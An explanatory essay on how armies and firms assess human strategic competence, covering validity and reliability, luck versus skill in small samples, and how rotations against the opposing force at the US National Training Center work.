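# How militaries and organizations assess human strategic competence

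## What strategic competence is and what it takes to assess it

Strategic competence is the ability to choose and adapt courses of action that reach goals against or among other agents who also choose and adapt. A general needs it to beat an enemy, and a chief executive needs it to take a market from a rival. Armies, navies and companies try to assess it before giving someone a command or an executive post. They pit candidates against live opponents in mock battles, run unscripted exercises, give candidates simulated work tasks, and review records of their past results. These practices are covered in the armed forces' own writing on training and command and in personnel psychology, which studies how well tests predict later job performance.

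A board deciding whether a colonel who has never fought a war should command a brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers, cannot stage a war to see how she would do against a real enemy. It has to rely on a substitute. Barry Watts (2008) wrote in *US Combat Training, Operational Art, and Strategic Competence* that before the attacks of September 2001, a US Army officer's advance to brigade and then division command depended heavily on performance at the National Training Center. This is the Army's desert training ground in California, where visiting brigades fight simulated battles against a resident enemy force. After 2001, combat tours in Iraq and Afghanistan counted for more. Whether either was a good substitute depends on what the board was looking for.

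### What the term covers

Writers on strategy disagree about what the word means. Military Strategy Magazine's *Defining Strategy* lists uses ranging from a definite course of action to a bag of tricks, and describes the skills that go with strategic thinking as ambiguous, confusing or lacking. After September 2001, Leonard Wong and four students at the US Army War College set out to identify the skills strategic leaders would need. They found long lists of knowledge, skills and abilities in the literature and reduced them to six "metacompetencies". The shorter list is easier to remember, but an assessor still has to decide what a candidate who has one of the six would do differently.

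Watts argues that strategy in a competitive situation means finding or creating advantages and exploiting them over time despite "the active opposition of a thinking, reactive adversary". On this view, a strategy is a guess about how others will respond, and the strategist has to revise that guess when they respond differently. The definition at the start of this section keeps this idea but is slightly broader, because commanders and executives also have to reckon with allies, subordinates and politicians who have plans of their own.

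Four neighboring qualities are easy to confuse with it.

Tactical skill is the ability to win the immediate fight. Watts illustrates it with an incident from the 1991 Gulf War, taken from the psychologist Gary Klein. Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley, the anti-air warfare officer on HMS Gloucester, saw a radar contact heading for his ship that was either an Iraqi Silkworm missile or a returning American aircraft. He fired, and it was a missile. Riley insisted that he had known within five seconds because the contact seemed to be accelerating, but the radar tape showed that he could not have detected any acceleration so early. An analyst eventually worked out that the real cue was that the contact had first appeared farther from the coast than a higher-flying aircraft would have. Riley showed great expertise, but he was solving a problem with only two possible answers, one of which was correct.

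Watts calls such problems "tame" and contrasts them with "wicked" problems, a term Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced in 1973 for social planning questions such as where to put a freeway. A wicked problem has no agreed statement and no definite end. Responses are better or worse rather than right or wrong, and each attempt changes the situation, so nobody can learn by starting over. Watts places strategy among the wicked problems. He also suggests that people solve tame problems by intuition and wicked ones by deliberate reasoning, with a single boundary between the two just above tactics. He labels this a supposition, and the support for it is weak. The existence of separate brain systems for intuition and reasoning does not show that the problems of colonels and generals divide neatly between them, and a brigade commander whose enemy has moved overnight also has to reason. A narrower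 claim is still defensible, that fast recognition built up by practice is poor evidence that someone can make sense of an unfamiliar problem.

General intelligence overlaps with strategic competence because both require hard thinking. Watts remarks that nobody will regularly beat a chess grandmaster by playing the first move that comes to mind. But the questions in an ordinary intelligence test do not change in response to the answers, and no opponent is trying to make the candidate fail.

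Leadership, the ability to get people to work together willingly and well, is different from strategic competence. The US Army looked at both in 2019, when it held trials of a new assessment for future commanders of battalions, the next unit down from a brigade. Everett Spain (2020), in *The Army's NFL Combine*, recounts that recent company commanders and senior sergeants sat in on candidates' interviews and then told the panel what working for each one would be like, which is evidence about leadership. They would have been honored to work for many of the candidates and were deeply wary of others. The organizers looked separately at cognitive ability and what they called strategic temperament, and Spain reports that the candidates varied widely in their promise as strategic leaders.

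Knowledge of doctrine, an army's official account of how to fight, is the easiest of the four to examine and perhaps the least informative. If every strategic problem is in some way new, a manual can provide terms for discussing it but not the solution. From 1995 to 2006, an Israeli military institute taught senior officers to design campaigns. Watts writes that it had them work on whiteboards instead of maps because maps tied their thinking to old assumptions. Credentials have a similar weakness. Since the mid-1970s, the US Army has used a personnel code, 6Z, to mark officers qualified for staff posts that involve analyzing strategic problems. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, the expertise behind the code eroded because officers also had to keep up ordinary military skills within a limited career.

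### The levels of war

Military theorists divide war into three levels, and an assessment of competence at one level may reveal little about competence at another. The strategic level concerns the purposes of the war and the means a country will commit to them. The tactical level concerns battles and engagements, down to the actions of a single tank crew. In the 1920s, Russian theorists began to describe an operational level in between, where commanders arrange battles into a campaign that serves the strategic purpose. Some writers add national policy as a fourth level, above strategy.

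Watts uses the 1991 war against Iraq as his example. At the strategic level, President George H. W. Bush wanted Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, its government restored and the Gulf secure. At the operational level, General Norman Schwarzkopf had to design a campaign to achieve this. With about 250,000 troops, he planned to send one corps straight into Kuwait. The plan became the wide "left hook" that Schwarzkopf carried out only after Bush agreed, at the end of October 1990, to send another 200,000. At the tactical level, an American armored cavalry regiment fought an Iraqi division in the desert.

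Brigades, like most of the units whose performance armies can observe in peacetime, fight at the tactical level, so most military assessments test tactical competence and infer operational and strategic competence from it. That inference is shaky. Watts cites the finding of US Joint Forces Command, the headquarters that collected lessons from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, that training had given American forces an overwhelming edge in tactics while critical operational capabilities remained "essentially untrained". He also points to the German army of 1939 to 1945, which fought better tactically than any of its opponents but lost the war, in part because Hitler invaded the Soviet Union without first putting German industry on a wartime footing. These cases show that armed forces can excel tactically without being competent at the higher levels, but because they concern whole forces, they do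 not prove that a good tactician makes a poor strategist.

Career paths widen the gap. Strategy first appears in a US Army officer's formal education after about ten years of service, and only a small number of officers in each year group go on to the senior colleges that teach it deliberately, according to another article in Military Strategy Magazine. By Spain's figure, close to 90 percent of the Army's generals once commanded a battalion. Boards that select battalion commanders largely on tactical evidence are therefore also choosing, years in advance, most of the officers who will be available for strategic posts.

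Britain has tried to test the transition directly through its Higher Command and Staff Course. As Watts described it in 2008, the course lasted about four months and took 31 people, including 24 serving British officers, mostly colonels and their equivalents. The staff, all graduates of the course, watched students write, argue and take part in exercises to identify those who could move from tactics to campaigns. For army officers, the final report weighed heavily in selection for brigade command. Watts believes that officers at this stage either have the necessary mental agility or lack it, so the course detects it rather than teaches it. His account is based on conversations with people involved in the course, and he does not compare how its graduates and other officers later performed.

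### The chain that every assessment follows

All these practices follow the same steps. Assessors present a situation, the person or unit acts in it, and the assessors score either the action or its outcome. They use the score to infer something about the person, which leads to a decision to promote, reject, or retrain them, or to take no action.

The National Training Center shows how each step can go wrong. The situation comes from a permanent opposing force, since 1994 the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays a realistic enemy against visiting units. A visiting brigade attacks or defends, and its commander makes decisions. Scoring those decisions by who won is of limited use. Officers of the regiment, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe how their force wears a brigade down across some fifteen kilometers of desert with drones, jamming and antitank weapons until it stops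 short of its objectives. If most visitors fare like that, the outcome cannot distinguish good commanders from bad ones, and the scorers have to judge the decisions themselves. The inference is harder still, because the board wants to know how one colonel would perform in a war, while the exercise was a tactical fight that also depended on the brigade's staff, its equipment and luck.

Four families of practice fill in the steps differently.

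| Practice | Where the situation comes from | What the scorers look at | What the inference has to bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated opponents | A permanent enemy unit fights each visitor | Simulated losses, ground won, the commander's decisions | From a unit to a person, and from tactics to strategy |
| Free-play exercises | Two sides choose their own actions, with no scripted outcome | Results that umpires, rules or computer models decide | From one contest, and one set of rulings, to a general ability |
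| Assessment centers | Staged work tasks, much the same for every candidate | Each person's behavior, which several trained assessors rate | From a few days of tasks to years in a post |
| Track records | Past posts, which nobody designed as a test | Results and the ratings of superiors | From old posts to a new and usually bigger one |

The families overlap. Battles at the National Training Center are also free play, since neither side follows a script. The Army's battalion commander program combined two families. A board ranked officers on their files, and the best-ranked then went through four days of tests and interviews. The first two families in the table include an adaptive opponent, which the definition of strategic competence requires, but no two candidates face quite the same problem. Assessment centers can give everyone the same problem, but an adaptive opponent is hard to fit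 into a standard task. Track records come from the most realistic situations, but assessors have the least control over them.

### Reliability, validity and the criterion

Psychologists use three terms to judge whether the step from score to inference is sound.

Reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same person agree. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms, and 74 a minute later, is unreliable. For a test of strategic ability, reliability is difficult even to check. An army cannot send a colonel through the same battle twice, because the second time she would already know what the enemy did. The test also changes over time. Over the winter of 2024 to 2025, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment reorganized itself around a new squadron of scouts, antitank vehicles and drones, so a brigade that trains against it now faces a different test from one that did so a few years earlier.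 Such changes are good for training, but they make it harder to compare commanders.

Validity is how well a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A written driving test may be reliable, ranking people consistently by their knowledge of road signs, but not valid for judging who can merge onto a busy highway. When a test is used for prediction, psychologists measure its validity by correlating scores with later results. *Terms to Remember*, a glossary from a university textbook, calls these correlations validity coefficients.

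The criterion is the later result that an assessment is checked against. A school that admits pupils by an entrance exam could check the exam against first-year grades, graduation, or how former pupils are doing at thirty. The same exam might look excellent by one of these criteria and useless by another, and choosing among them means deciding what the school is for.

The natural criterion for judging the colonel is success in war, but she may never fight one. Tactical skill can sometimes be judged by combat results. In the last 13 months of the US bombing campaign that ended in 1968, Navy F-4 fighter crews shot down three North Vietnamese jets and lost six of their own. In a 13-month period that began in January 1972, after the Navy had founded its Topgun school, they shot down 24 and lost two. Watts gives Topgun most of the credit, though the crews also had a better missile by then. Strategy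 rarely produces such clear evidence. Even for the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, which ended as its makers hoped, Watts claims only a correlation between the policy and the result.

Armies therefore use promotion or later ratings as the criterion, which can become circular. If good results at the National Training Center helped officers win brigade commands, then brigade commanders' good results there don't show that the training center is a good test. Disagreement between two methods is also hard to interpret. In the Army's 2019 trials, the new assessment moved 23 candidates an average of eight places from where the board had ranked them. One method may have captured something the other missed, or one or both may have been noisy, and without an independent criterion nobody can tell which.

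For Spain, the program's basic risk was whether the Army could be confident that it had identified the right qualities and could measure them reliably. When Spain wrote in January 2020, the program's first full round was only starting, so the scores could not yet be compared with participants' later careers. Civilian employers face the same demand. The reference work for US practice is the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, a guideline from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP). The American Psychological Association approved its fifth edition in 2018.

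### Assessing to train and assessing to select

The decision is the last step in the chain, but it changes the steps before it. An assessment can be used for training, to decide what a person should practice next, or for selection, to decide who gets the job. People behave differently in the two cases, even when the tasks are identical.

Congress and the public know the National Training Center as a place to learn; the Army created it in 1981 to prepare units to "win the first fight". Commanders who come to learn have good reason to try a risky plan, fail, and find out why, but those who believe the result will decide their next post have reason to repeat what has worked before and hide their mistakes. According to Watts, both motives were at work before 2001. The scores from those years therefore partly measured how officers handled being watched.

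Spain noticed several effects of this kind in the Army's trials. Candidates praised the new process in their exit interviews, but he doubted the praise because they might have feared that criticism would hurt their chances, even though the scoring was already over. He recommended anonymous written feedback. He also worried that the board's original ranking would leak. An officer who knew she ranked near the top would have little to gain from four days of tests, and a friendly general could get her out of them by saying her unit could not spare her that week. The generals on the interview panels kept the two purposes apart by each submitting a verdict on the candidate before the panel talked openly about three strengths and three things to improve.

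Training and selection also conflict over secrecy, because good training shares the standard with everyone while fair selection keeps the questions hidden. The Army's task force published many of its scoring guides but protected the questions. Spain expected commanders to respond by coaching their officers in writing and public speaking, and he counted that as a benefit. It probably is, but it also means that a high score may partly reflect how seriously an officer's commander took coaching.

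Selecting officers also makes enemies. The Israeli institute that had its students work on white boards began as a place of study but came to influence which officers received senior commands, and Watts identifies that influence as a particular source of resentment in the armored corps. In May 2006, a year after the institute's main protector stepped down as chief of staff, the army suspended the institute's two leading figures over alleged billing irregularities, and the experiment ended.

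## Why skill is hard to separate from luck, resources and opponents

The air battles after Topgun's founding gave the Navy 26 results for judging the school's training, which it could pool because it cared more about the training than about any one pilot. A promotion board has to choose between individual generals, so it cannot pool their records, and few generals ever command in 26 battles. A general's record also reflects chance, the quality of the enemy, and the troops and equipment that came with the post.

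### Too few contests

Suppose an average commander wins half of all contests and a good one wins 60 percent. To tell them apart by their records, an assessor needs to see enough contests for a statistical test to meet the conventional standard, which is to mistake an average commander for a good one only 5 percent of the time and to identify a good one 80 percent of the time.

After *n* independent contests, a commander's share of wins scatters around its true value *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the average commander this is 0.5/√*n*. To keep false alarms at 5 percent, counting unusually bad records as well as unusually good ones, the assessor flags only records more than 1.96 standard deviations from one half. The upper cutoff is therefore 0.5 + 0.980/√*n*. The good commander's record has a standard deviation of 0.490/√*n*, and it clears the cutoff 80 percent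 of the time if the cutoff lies 0.84 standard deviations below 0.6, at 0.6 − 0.412/√*n*. Setting the two expressions equal gives

0.1 = (0.980 + 0.412)/√*n*

so √*n* is 13.92 and *n* is 194. For a commander who wins 55 percent of the time, the gap on the left shrinks to 0.05, the 0.412 becomes 0.419, and *n* rises to 783. Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of contests. A general who fought one battle a month would need sixteen years to demonstrate a 60 percent win rate. Only overwhelming superiority shows up quickly: about 20 contests are enough for someone who wins 80 percent.

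Military reputations often rest on short records. If 1,000 commanders each fight five battles and every battle is a coin flip, each commander has a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five, so about 31 will have perfect records. A perfect record is still weak evidence of skill when some commanders are better than others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 have a 60 percent chance of winning each battle and the other 900 have a 50 percent chance. About eight of the skilled group and 28 of the rest will win all five. A board that promotes someone with a perfect record then has a little more than a one in five chance of getting a skilled commander, compared with one in ten if it chose at random.

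Streaks are not always due to chance. *Synchronized bursts of productivity and success in individual careers* cites two studies that found "hot streaks", or periods of persistently better performance than usual, among artists, film directors, scientists and athletes. In both studies, the researchers argued that chance did not explain the streaks. The paper also cites a study that found luck played a role in every creative field it examined. Both findings can be true, but it takes a long record of works or games to tell a hot streak from a lucky one, and five battles are too few.

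### One exercise is a noisy measurement

Exercises supply more contests than wars do, but each one measures the commander poorly if much of the result depends on chance. The standard model treats a score as the sum of a stable part, which belongs to the person, and noise, which changes every time. Reliability is the stable part's share of the variance in scores. If an exercise has a reliability of 0.2, one fifth of the variance among commanders is stable and four fifths is noise. Averaging the scores of 16 exercises leaves the stable variance unchanged and divides the noise variance by 16, which reduces it from four times the stable variance to a quarter of it. Reliability is then 1/1.25, or 0.8, a level that testers often ask for.

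The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. If one exercise has reliability *r*, the average of *k* exercises has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

| Exercises averaged | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, starting from 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

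The starting value of 0.2 is only an illustration, but it is not unreasonable for a battle between two brigades. A visit to the National Training Center includes about two weeks of simulated combat, so sixteen visits would take one colonel about 32 weeks. Low reliability also limits prediction, because a score's correlation with any later result cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. For a reliability of 0.2, that limit is about 0.45, even if the exercise tests exactly the right ability.

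Personnel psychologists take the need to average for granted. *The Role of Measurement Characteristics in Observed Departures from Normality* (Beck, Beatty and Sackett, 2013) lists seven requirements that a performance measure must meet before it can describe how performance varies among workers. One is that the measure combine several behaviors.

The averaging formula assumes that only the person's ability repeats from one exercise to the next. If a colonel brings the same staff and the same well-maintained tanks every time, the formula counts their quality as part of the colonel's stable score. The average of sixteen exercises could then be a very reliable measure of the brigade but a poor measure of the colonel.

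### The opponent is part of the score

A win rate means little without knowing how strong the opponents were. Chess ratings account for this because they are based on each player's wins and losses against other rated players. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) mention chess ratings as one of the rare cases in which a standardized measure establishes how good an expert is.

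A rating puts every player on one scale, which works only if skill is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C. Contests of strategy can break this rule. Suppose commander A attacks at once, B takes time to build up a large force, and C digs in and counterattacks. A catches B unprepared, B's larger force breaks through C's defenses, and C wears down A's hasty attack. The table gives each commander's chance of beating the others, with invented numbers.

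| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander A | – | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Commander B | 30% | – | 70% | 50% |
| Commander C | 70% | 30% | – | 50% |

Suppose commander A beats B in 70 percent of battles, B beats C in 70 percent, and C beats A in 70 percent, so all three have the same average. If B is the resident enemy at a training center, A wins 70 percent of the battles there and C wins 30 percent. The board therefore promotes A, who would lose to C seven times out of ten. A wartime enemy who has studied A will choose to fight like C.

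An army can reduce the problem by training against several opponents with different styles. But to learn how a commander does against each one, it has to divide an already small number of contests among them.

### The commander's army

*Pushing your luck*, a review of research on athletes, defines good luck as an advantage that a person gains over their peers without conscious effort, such as access to competent instructors and good training facilities. A colonel who takes over a well-trained brigade is lucky in the same sense.

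Suppose that one colonel wins 70 percent of her battles with a strong brigade and another wins 50 percent of his with a weak one. If they traded brigades, she might win 45 percent and he might win 75 percent. He would then be the better commander by five points with either brigade, even though her original record was 20 points higher, and the strong brigade would add 25 points to either colonel's win rate. No one could learn this from their original records alone. Even after a trade, telling 45 percent from 50 percent with the same error rates as before would take more than 1,500 battles from each colonel.

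Armies move officers between units, which gives assessors a rough way to separate an officer's skill from the strength of the unit. This helps less if officers with good records get the best units, since their next results will then look good too. Also, if a colonel trained her brigade herself, some of its strength is her achievement, and an assessor who credits all of it to the brigade is unfair to her.

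At the higher levels, resources can determine which strategies are possible. Schwarzkopf's "left hook" depended on the extra troops the president sent, so the White House deserves part of the credit for its success. Researchers who study chief executives face the same difficulty with firms. Beck and colleagues' requirements include comparable jobs, which two generals in different wars do not have.

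### Selection hides the evidence

An army learns how well an officer commands a brigade only if it gives that officer a brigade. This causes range restriction, the distortion that arises when outcomes are known only for people who were selected. In the following made-up example, eight officers take part in an exercise where 8 is the best score.

| Exercise score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
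| Performance in brigade command | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Promoted | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Across all eight officers, exercise scores and later performance correlate at 0.76, which is very high for a selection test. But the army promotes only the top four scorers, so nobody sees how the other four would have done. Among the top four, the correlation is zero. Anyone who checked the scores against the results would conclude that the exercise was worthless, although it had correctly separated the better half from the worse.

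Real cases are rarely so extreme. When scores follow a bell curve, the correlation among the people selected is ρ*u*/√(1 − ρ² + ρ²*u*²), where ρ is the correlation among all candidates and *u* is the spread of scores among those selected divided by the spread among all candidates. If ρ is 0.5 and the army promotes the top fifth, *u* is about 0.47, and the observed correlation drops to about 0.26. Psychologists can rearrange the formula to estimate ρ, though they dispute how far to trust such corrections.

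Selection also makes luck matter more among the people who remain. Suppose that skill and luck each account for half of the variation in junior officers' results. If the army could identify and promote exactly the most skilled fifth, skill would account for only about 18 percent of the variation among those promoted, because their skill would vary much less while their luck would vary as much as before. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) traces this idea to the organization theorist James March, who in 1977 described the careers of senior executives as almost random. March tested it on school superintendents in Wisconsin, whose records largely fit a model in which all had the same chances of promotion or dismissal. The superintendents may still have been skilled, but if they were all about equally good, their careers could not show which of them was best.

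### When the best result is a warning

The officer with the most spectacular success may not be the best choice, as the model in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) shows. In the model, as Liu and Tsay explain it, results depend on merit and on how strongly early results reinforce themselves. An early victory may bring reinforcements, better intelligence and a frightened enemy, which make the next victory easier. Where this feedback is strong, a lucky start can grow into a triumph. If people differ less in merit than in the strength of the feedback around them, the most extreme results come mainly from people in situations where luck counts most.

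A simplified version without the feedback shows the effect. Suppose generals' skill has a standard deviation of one point. Half of them serve on quiet fronts, where chance adds variation with a standard deviation of half a point to their results, and half on volatile fronts, where that standard deviation is three points. A general whose result is two points above average has an expected skill 0.78 points above average, but one whose result is four points above average has an expected skill only 0.43 points above average. Almost no general on a quiet front gets a result that good, so this general probably served on a volatile front, where such a result is mostly luck.

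Liu and Tsay report a similar pattern for 8,297 musical acts on the US Billboard 100 chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 were predicted to peak between 40 and 45 at best with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. Liu and Tsay advise record labels to sign these second-best acts rather than the most successful ones.

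How far this applies to war is uncertain. Liu and Tsay's work on academic papers found that success was misleading in a different range, among moderately successful papers, where those with more citations could get fewer votes for impact in their survey. An assessor would need to know how chance and reinforcement work in a particular kind of war before giving its most successful general a lower rating. The argument does justify asking how much the situation magnified an early advantage.

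In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) used a formal model to show that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event may be a poor forecaster, because a person who keeps making bold predictions will be right about a few rare events and wrong about many others. An intelligence officer who predicted a surprise attack deserves credit only after someone has checked how many other attacks he predicted that never happened.

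### Late and missing feedback

When records are this thin, boards rely on the judgment of experienced officers, and commanders rely on their own. Kahneman and Klein argue that such judgment can be trusted only when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An experienced fire captain who senses that a building is about to collapse meets both conditions, but a stock trader with a hunch about a share does not, because any public information that predicted the price would already have changed it. People's confidence in a judgment doesn't show whether it is sound, since a baseless hunch can feel just as convincing as a good one.

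Kahneman and Klein list warfare, along with poker, as an environment that is both valid and uncertain. Good moves reliably improve the chances without guaranteeing a win, so there is a skill to find. They put long-term forecasts of political events near the opposite extreme, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated and experienced experts did no better at them than untrained newspaper readers. Strategic command has features of both environments. Feedback on long-term judgments is, in Kahneman and Klein's words, "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A company commander can learn within hours how the enemy spotted his tanks, but a general who recommends a war aim may wait years to find out whether it was wise, and by then so much else has happened that the answer is open to argument.

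People also give the wrong weight to the feedback they do get. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization* recounts an argument by Daniel Levinthal and James March that organizations learn shortsightedly because they notice feedback close in time and place more than distant feedback. A commander may therefore learn a lot about running a staff smoothly but little about whether the campaign made sense. People can also learn the wrong lesson from luck. *Learning in a noisy world* describes a plan to have 800 people learn about negotiation from trials with some misleading results. After a pilot study, it predicts that lucky successes will harm learning more than unlucky failures, which fits a familiar worry that armies learn the wrong lessons from victory.

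Assessors also work with poor feedback. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training with field tests and interviews. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could tell how that person would do in combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that the predictions had almost no validity, yet he remained just as confident about individual cases. He named this the illusion of validity. A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau listed personnel selectors, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among the professions in which experienced people perform poorly.

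Organizations that cannot wait for more cases try to learn more from the ones they have. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways they draw lessons from rare events. One is to examine an event in more detail, from more points of view and for more kinds of consequences. The other is to imagine or simulate events that nearly happened or could have happened. March and colleagues were cautious about both methods and did not claim that they reliably produce agreement, valid knowledge or better performance. Even when people firmly agree on an interpretation of a battle, it may be wrong.

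Militaries study past battles both by reconstructing what happened and by simulating alternatives. War Room (2026), an online publication of the US Army War College, described a program by the research organization RAND that began with a traditional tour of the Gettysburg battlefield and added a wargame in which players tried alternatives. A group of British scholars took simulation much further in a 2024 book on past battles. Rocky Mountain Navy's *Bookshelf 25 1 Quantifying Counterfactual Military History* (2025), a blog review, quotes their description of simple computer wargames run thousands or millions of times to estimate how likely the historical outcome was. If the models are sound, this helps an assessor decide how much credit a victory deserves, because a victory is more impressive if the winning side usually loses in the simulations than if it nearly always wins. But running a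 model more times adds no evidence about the real battle beyond what went into building it, and the results cannot show whether the winner's unusual choice was insight or luck.

### Replies

A board can use evidence that falls short of significance at the 5 percent level, because it has to fill a post and weak evidence is better than none. Suppose one officer wins 60 percent of contests and another wins half. If the board has seen each of them fight five times and picks the one with more wins, tossing a coin if they are tied, it will pick the better officer about 62 percent of the time. With 20 contests each, the figure is about 74 percent. These are modest gains over a coin toss, but an army that makes hundreds of such choices will end up with noticeably better commanders. The evidence is still too weak to support strong claims about any one of them.

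Assessors can also learn more from each contest by recording the margin of victory instead of only who won. If margins follow a bell curve with a known spread, the 194 contests needed to identify a 60 percent winner drop to about 123. Giving everyone the same starting situation removes more noise. In duplicate bridge, organizers compare the results of different pairs playing the same hands, so nobody wins merely by getting good cards. If the luck of the situation accounts for three of the four parts of noise in the exercise with a reliability of 0.2, using the same situation for everyone raises its reliability to 0.5, and four repetitions become as reliable as sixteen were before. This works less well with an adaptive opponent, because two battles that begin identically can look quite different after the first few moves.

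Historical cases can partly solve the problem of late feedback. *Predicting The Past* (2026) argues that historians and social scientists should make explicit predictions about past events and test them. Similarly, an assessor could describe an obscure campaign up to a turning point, ask candidates what happened next, and score their answers the same day. This works only if the candidates do not recognize the campaign, and it tests whether they can foresee events, which is only part of being able to shape them.

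The most ambitious approach is to judge the decision and ignore the result. A commander who scouted, kept a reserve and planned for the most likely countermove made a good decision even if a sandstorm ruined the plan. Kahneman and Klein's classification of warfare supports this approach because it treats war as an activity in which good moves improve the chances of success. If they did not, there would be little to judge. Judging decisions also produces many more observations, because one exercise contains dozens of decisions. However, decisions in the same battle depend on one another, so they count for less than the same number from separate battles.

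It is hard to tell whether a decision was good without looking at its results. Aguinis et al., writing about jobs in general, define performance by results. They quote an earlier argument that this is most appropriate when workers already have the needed skills, when behavior and results are obviously related, and when there are many ways to do the job right. Strategy clearly meets the third condition but clearly fails the second. Because there are many right ways to fight, a checklist of good behavior will penalize original commanders, but scoring by results is unfair to unlucky commanders because behavior and results are only loosely linked.

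In practice, assessors of decisions rely on the opinion of respected peers, which is also how researchers usually identify experts in fields without ratings. Judges tend to rate a decision by how it turned out, a habit psychologists call outcome bias, so they should give their ratings before they learn the result. They are also inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a statistical model of each of 29 clinicians from that clinician's own diagnoses. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians because they applied the same rule every time. An army could likewise write down how its best judges weigh a commander's decisions and apply those weights uniformly. To check the weights, though, it would need a reliable criterion and a body of similar cases, which Kahneman and Klein list among the conditions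 for using such a formula at all.

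## Dedicated opposing forces at live training centers

An army needs many similar battles to judge many commanders' decisions by the same standard. Training centers come closest to providing them, because a resident opposing force fights each visiting unit on the same ground while instruments record movement and fire. The U.S. Army keeps the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment at the National Training Center, an airborne infantry battalion in Louisiana, and another infantry battalion in Germany as permanent opposing forces. According to *Military Readiness* (1999), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, the three centers cost about $1 billion a year in the late 1990s, and units based in the United States visited one about every 18 months.

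### One rotation, from arrival to final review

A rotation, which is one unit's visit to the center, starts with several days of unloading and preparation. When GAO audited the National Training Center, visiting brigades shipped their own trucks but drew tanks and other tracked vehicles from a stock at the center, many of them older models than the crews used at home. On average, 15 percent of tank and fighting vehicle crews missed training because their vehicles broke down. A commander could therefore start with fewer working tanks than his plan assumed, through no fault of his own.

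Crews then fit the equipment that determines simulated casualties. The Army's original system was the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System (MILES). When a soldier fires, an emitter on the weapon sends out a laser beam, and sensors on soldiers and vehicles register hits. By 2025 the center had replaced MILES with newer laser gear called TESS, except on some Stryker armored vehicles. The National Training Center's *Exercise Operating Procedures* (2025), the rulebook for visiting units, bars any soldier or vehicle from fighting without working gear unless the center grants an exception.

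For the next 14 training days, the 52nd Infantry Division acts as the brigade's superior headquarters and controls the exercise. The division's intelligence staff decide what the brigade learns from simulated satellites and other national sources, and they can withhold or alter reports to suit the scenario. At least one observer coach trainer, an experienced soldier who applies the rules and coaches the unit, accompanies every company. Permanent observers take a four-day course and finish qualifying within two rotations, while guest observers take a two-day class.

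When a laser hits a vehicle, a light on the vehicle flashes. Two flashes mean a near miss, four mean the vehicle has lost either its ability to move or its ability to shoot, and continuous flashing means it is dead. A vehicle that loses both abilities is also dead. If a crew drives on after losing mobility, the center's tracking system should detect it and kill the vehicle as a penalty.

Under the rulebook, "TESS rules the battlefield!", but observers still decide many outcomes. They overrule the lasers when something covers a sensor, and when a real shell would have killed people with fragments, which a laser cannot simulate. A laser also stops at a bush that a bullet would pass through, so soldiers may not use thin cover to defeat it. Some sniper rifles have no emitter, so the sniper points out a target to an observer, a teammate fires a blank, and a second observer near the target announces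 the result. To kill a sleeping crew silently, a soldier must creep to within five meters with an observer beside him, who then wakes the crew and declares them dead.

Every squad carries at least one kit that reports its position. If the signal drops, an observer calls in the squad's location every 15 minutes or every 400 meters so that the center can still show the squad on the map in the after-action review, a structured discussion of what happened, why, and what to change. Observers also send their reports to analysts, who help build the reviews for the battalions and the brigade. Suppose that a company lost eight tanks in a pass. The map shows that its scouts stopped two kilometers short, and an observer remembers that the commander never asked where they were. The company's officers work out that nobody had the job of telling him, which they can fix before the next battle.

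A brigade must process its simulated losses to get them back for the next battle. A wounded soldier rejoins after medics have treated him and an observer has checked the treatment. A soldier counted as killed goes to the brigade's collection point for the dead, his battalion files a casualty report, and he normally returns about two hours after the process is complete. The brigade requests replacements for destroyed vehicles through the division, and some equipment may be unavailable for up to 24 hours. A brigade that evacuates and reports its losses efficiently gets its soldiers back sooner, so its strength in the next battle depends partly on its medics and clerks.

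Observers can also revive people for the sake of training. An important leader may return to the fight, though he must move to another vehicle if his own was damaged or destroyed. If a column drives into a minefield and loses several vehicles, the senior trainer may count the first ones as destroyed and restore those behind. The commander of the observers may restore whole units. This helps with training, because a brigade with no tanks left can't practice the next day's attack. But it makes it harder to judge commanders from the record, because one may lose two vehicles and another ten for the same mistake.

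The rotation also includes live-fire exercises against targets, and the unit leaves with material on its performance. In 1999 GAO found that commanders got less from rotations than they could have because the take-home material was poor, units had few chances to train on their weaknesses at home, and many of the people who had learned the lessons soon left.

### Why the opposing force usually wins

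In *Insights from the National Training Center's Opposing Force, Pt. 1* (1999), the regiment's commander, Colonel John Rosenberger, asked how his soldiers could win almost every battle with equipment from the 1960s and 1970s. They came from the same Army as the visiting brigades, and about 40 percent of them left each year, so the regiment had to train about 1,000 new soldiers and sergeants. He concluded that the regiment had realized its full potential and that the visiting brigades, under the conditions of the time, could not realize theirs.

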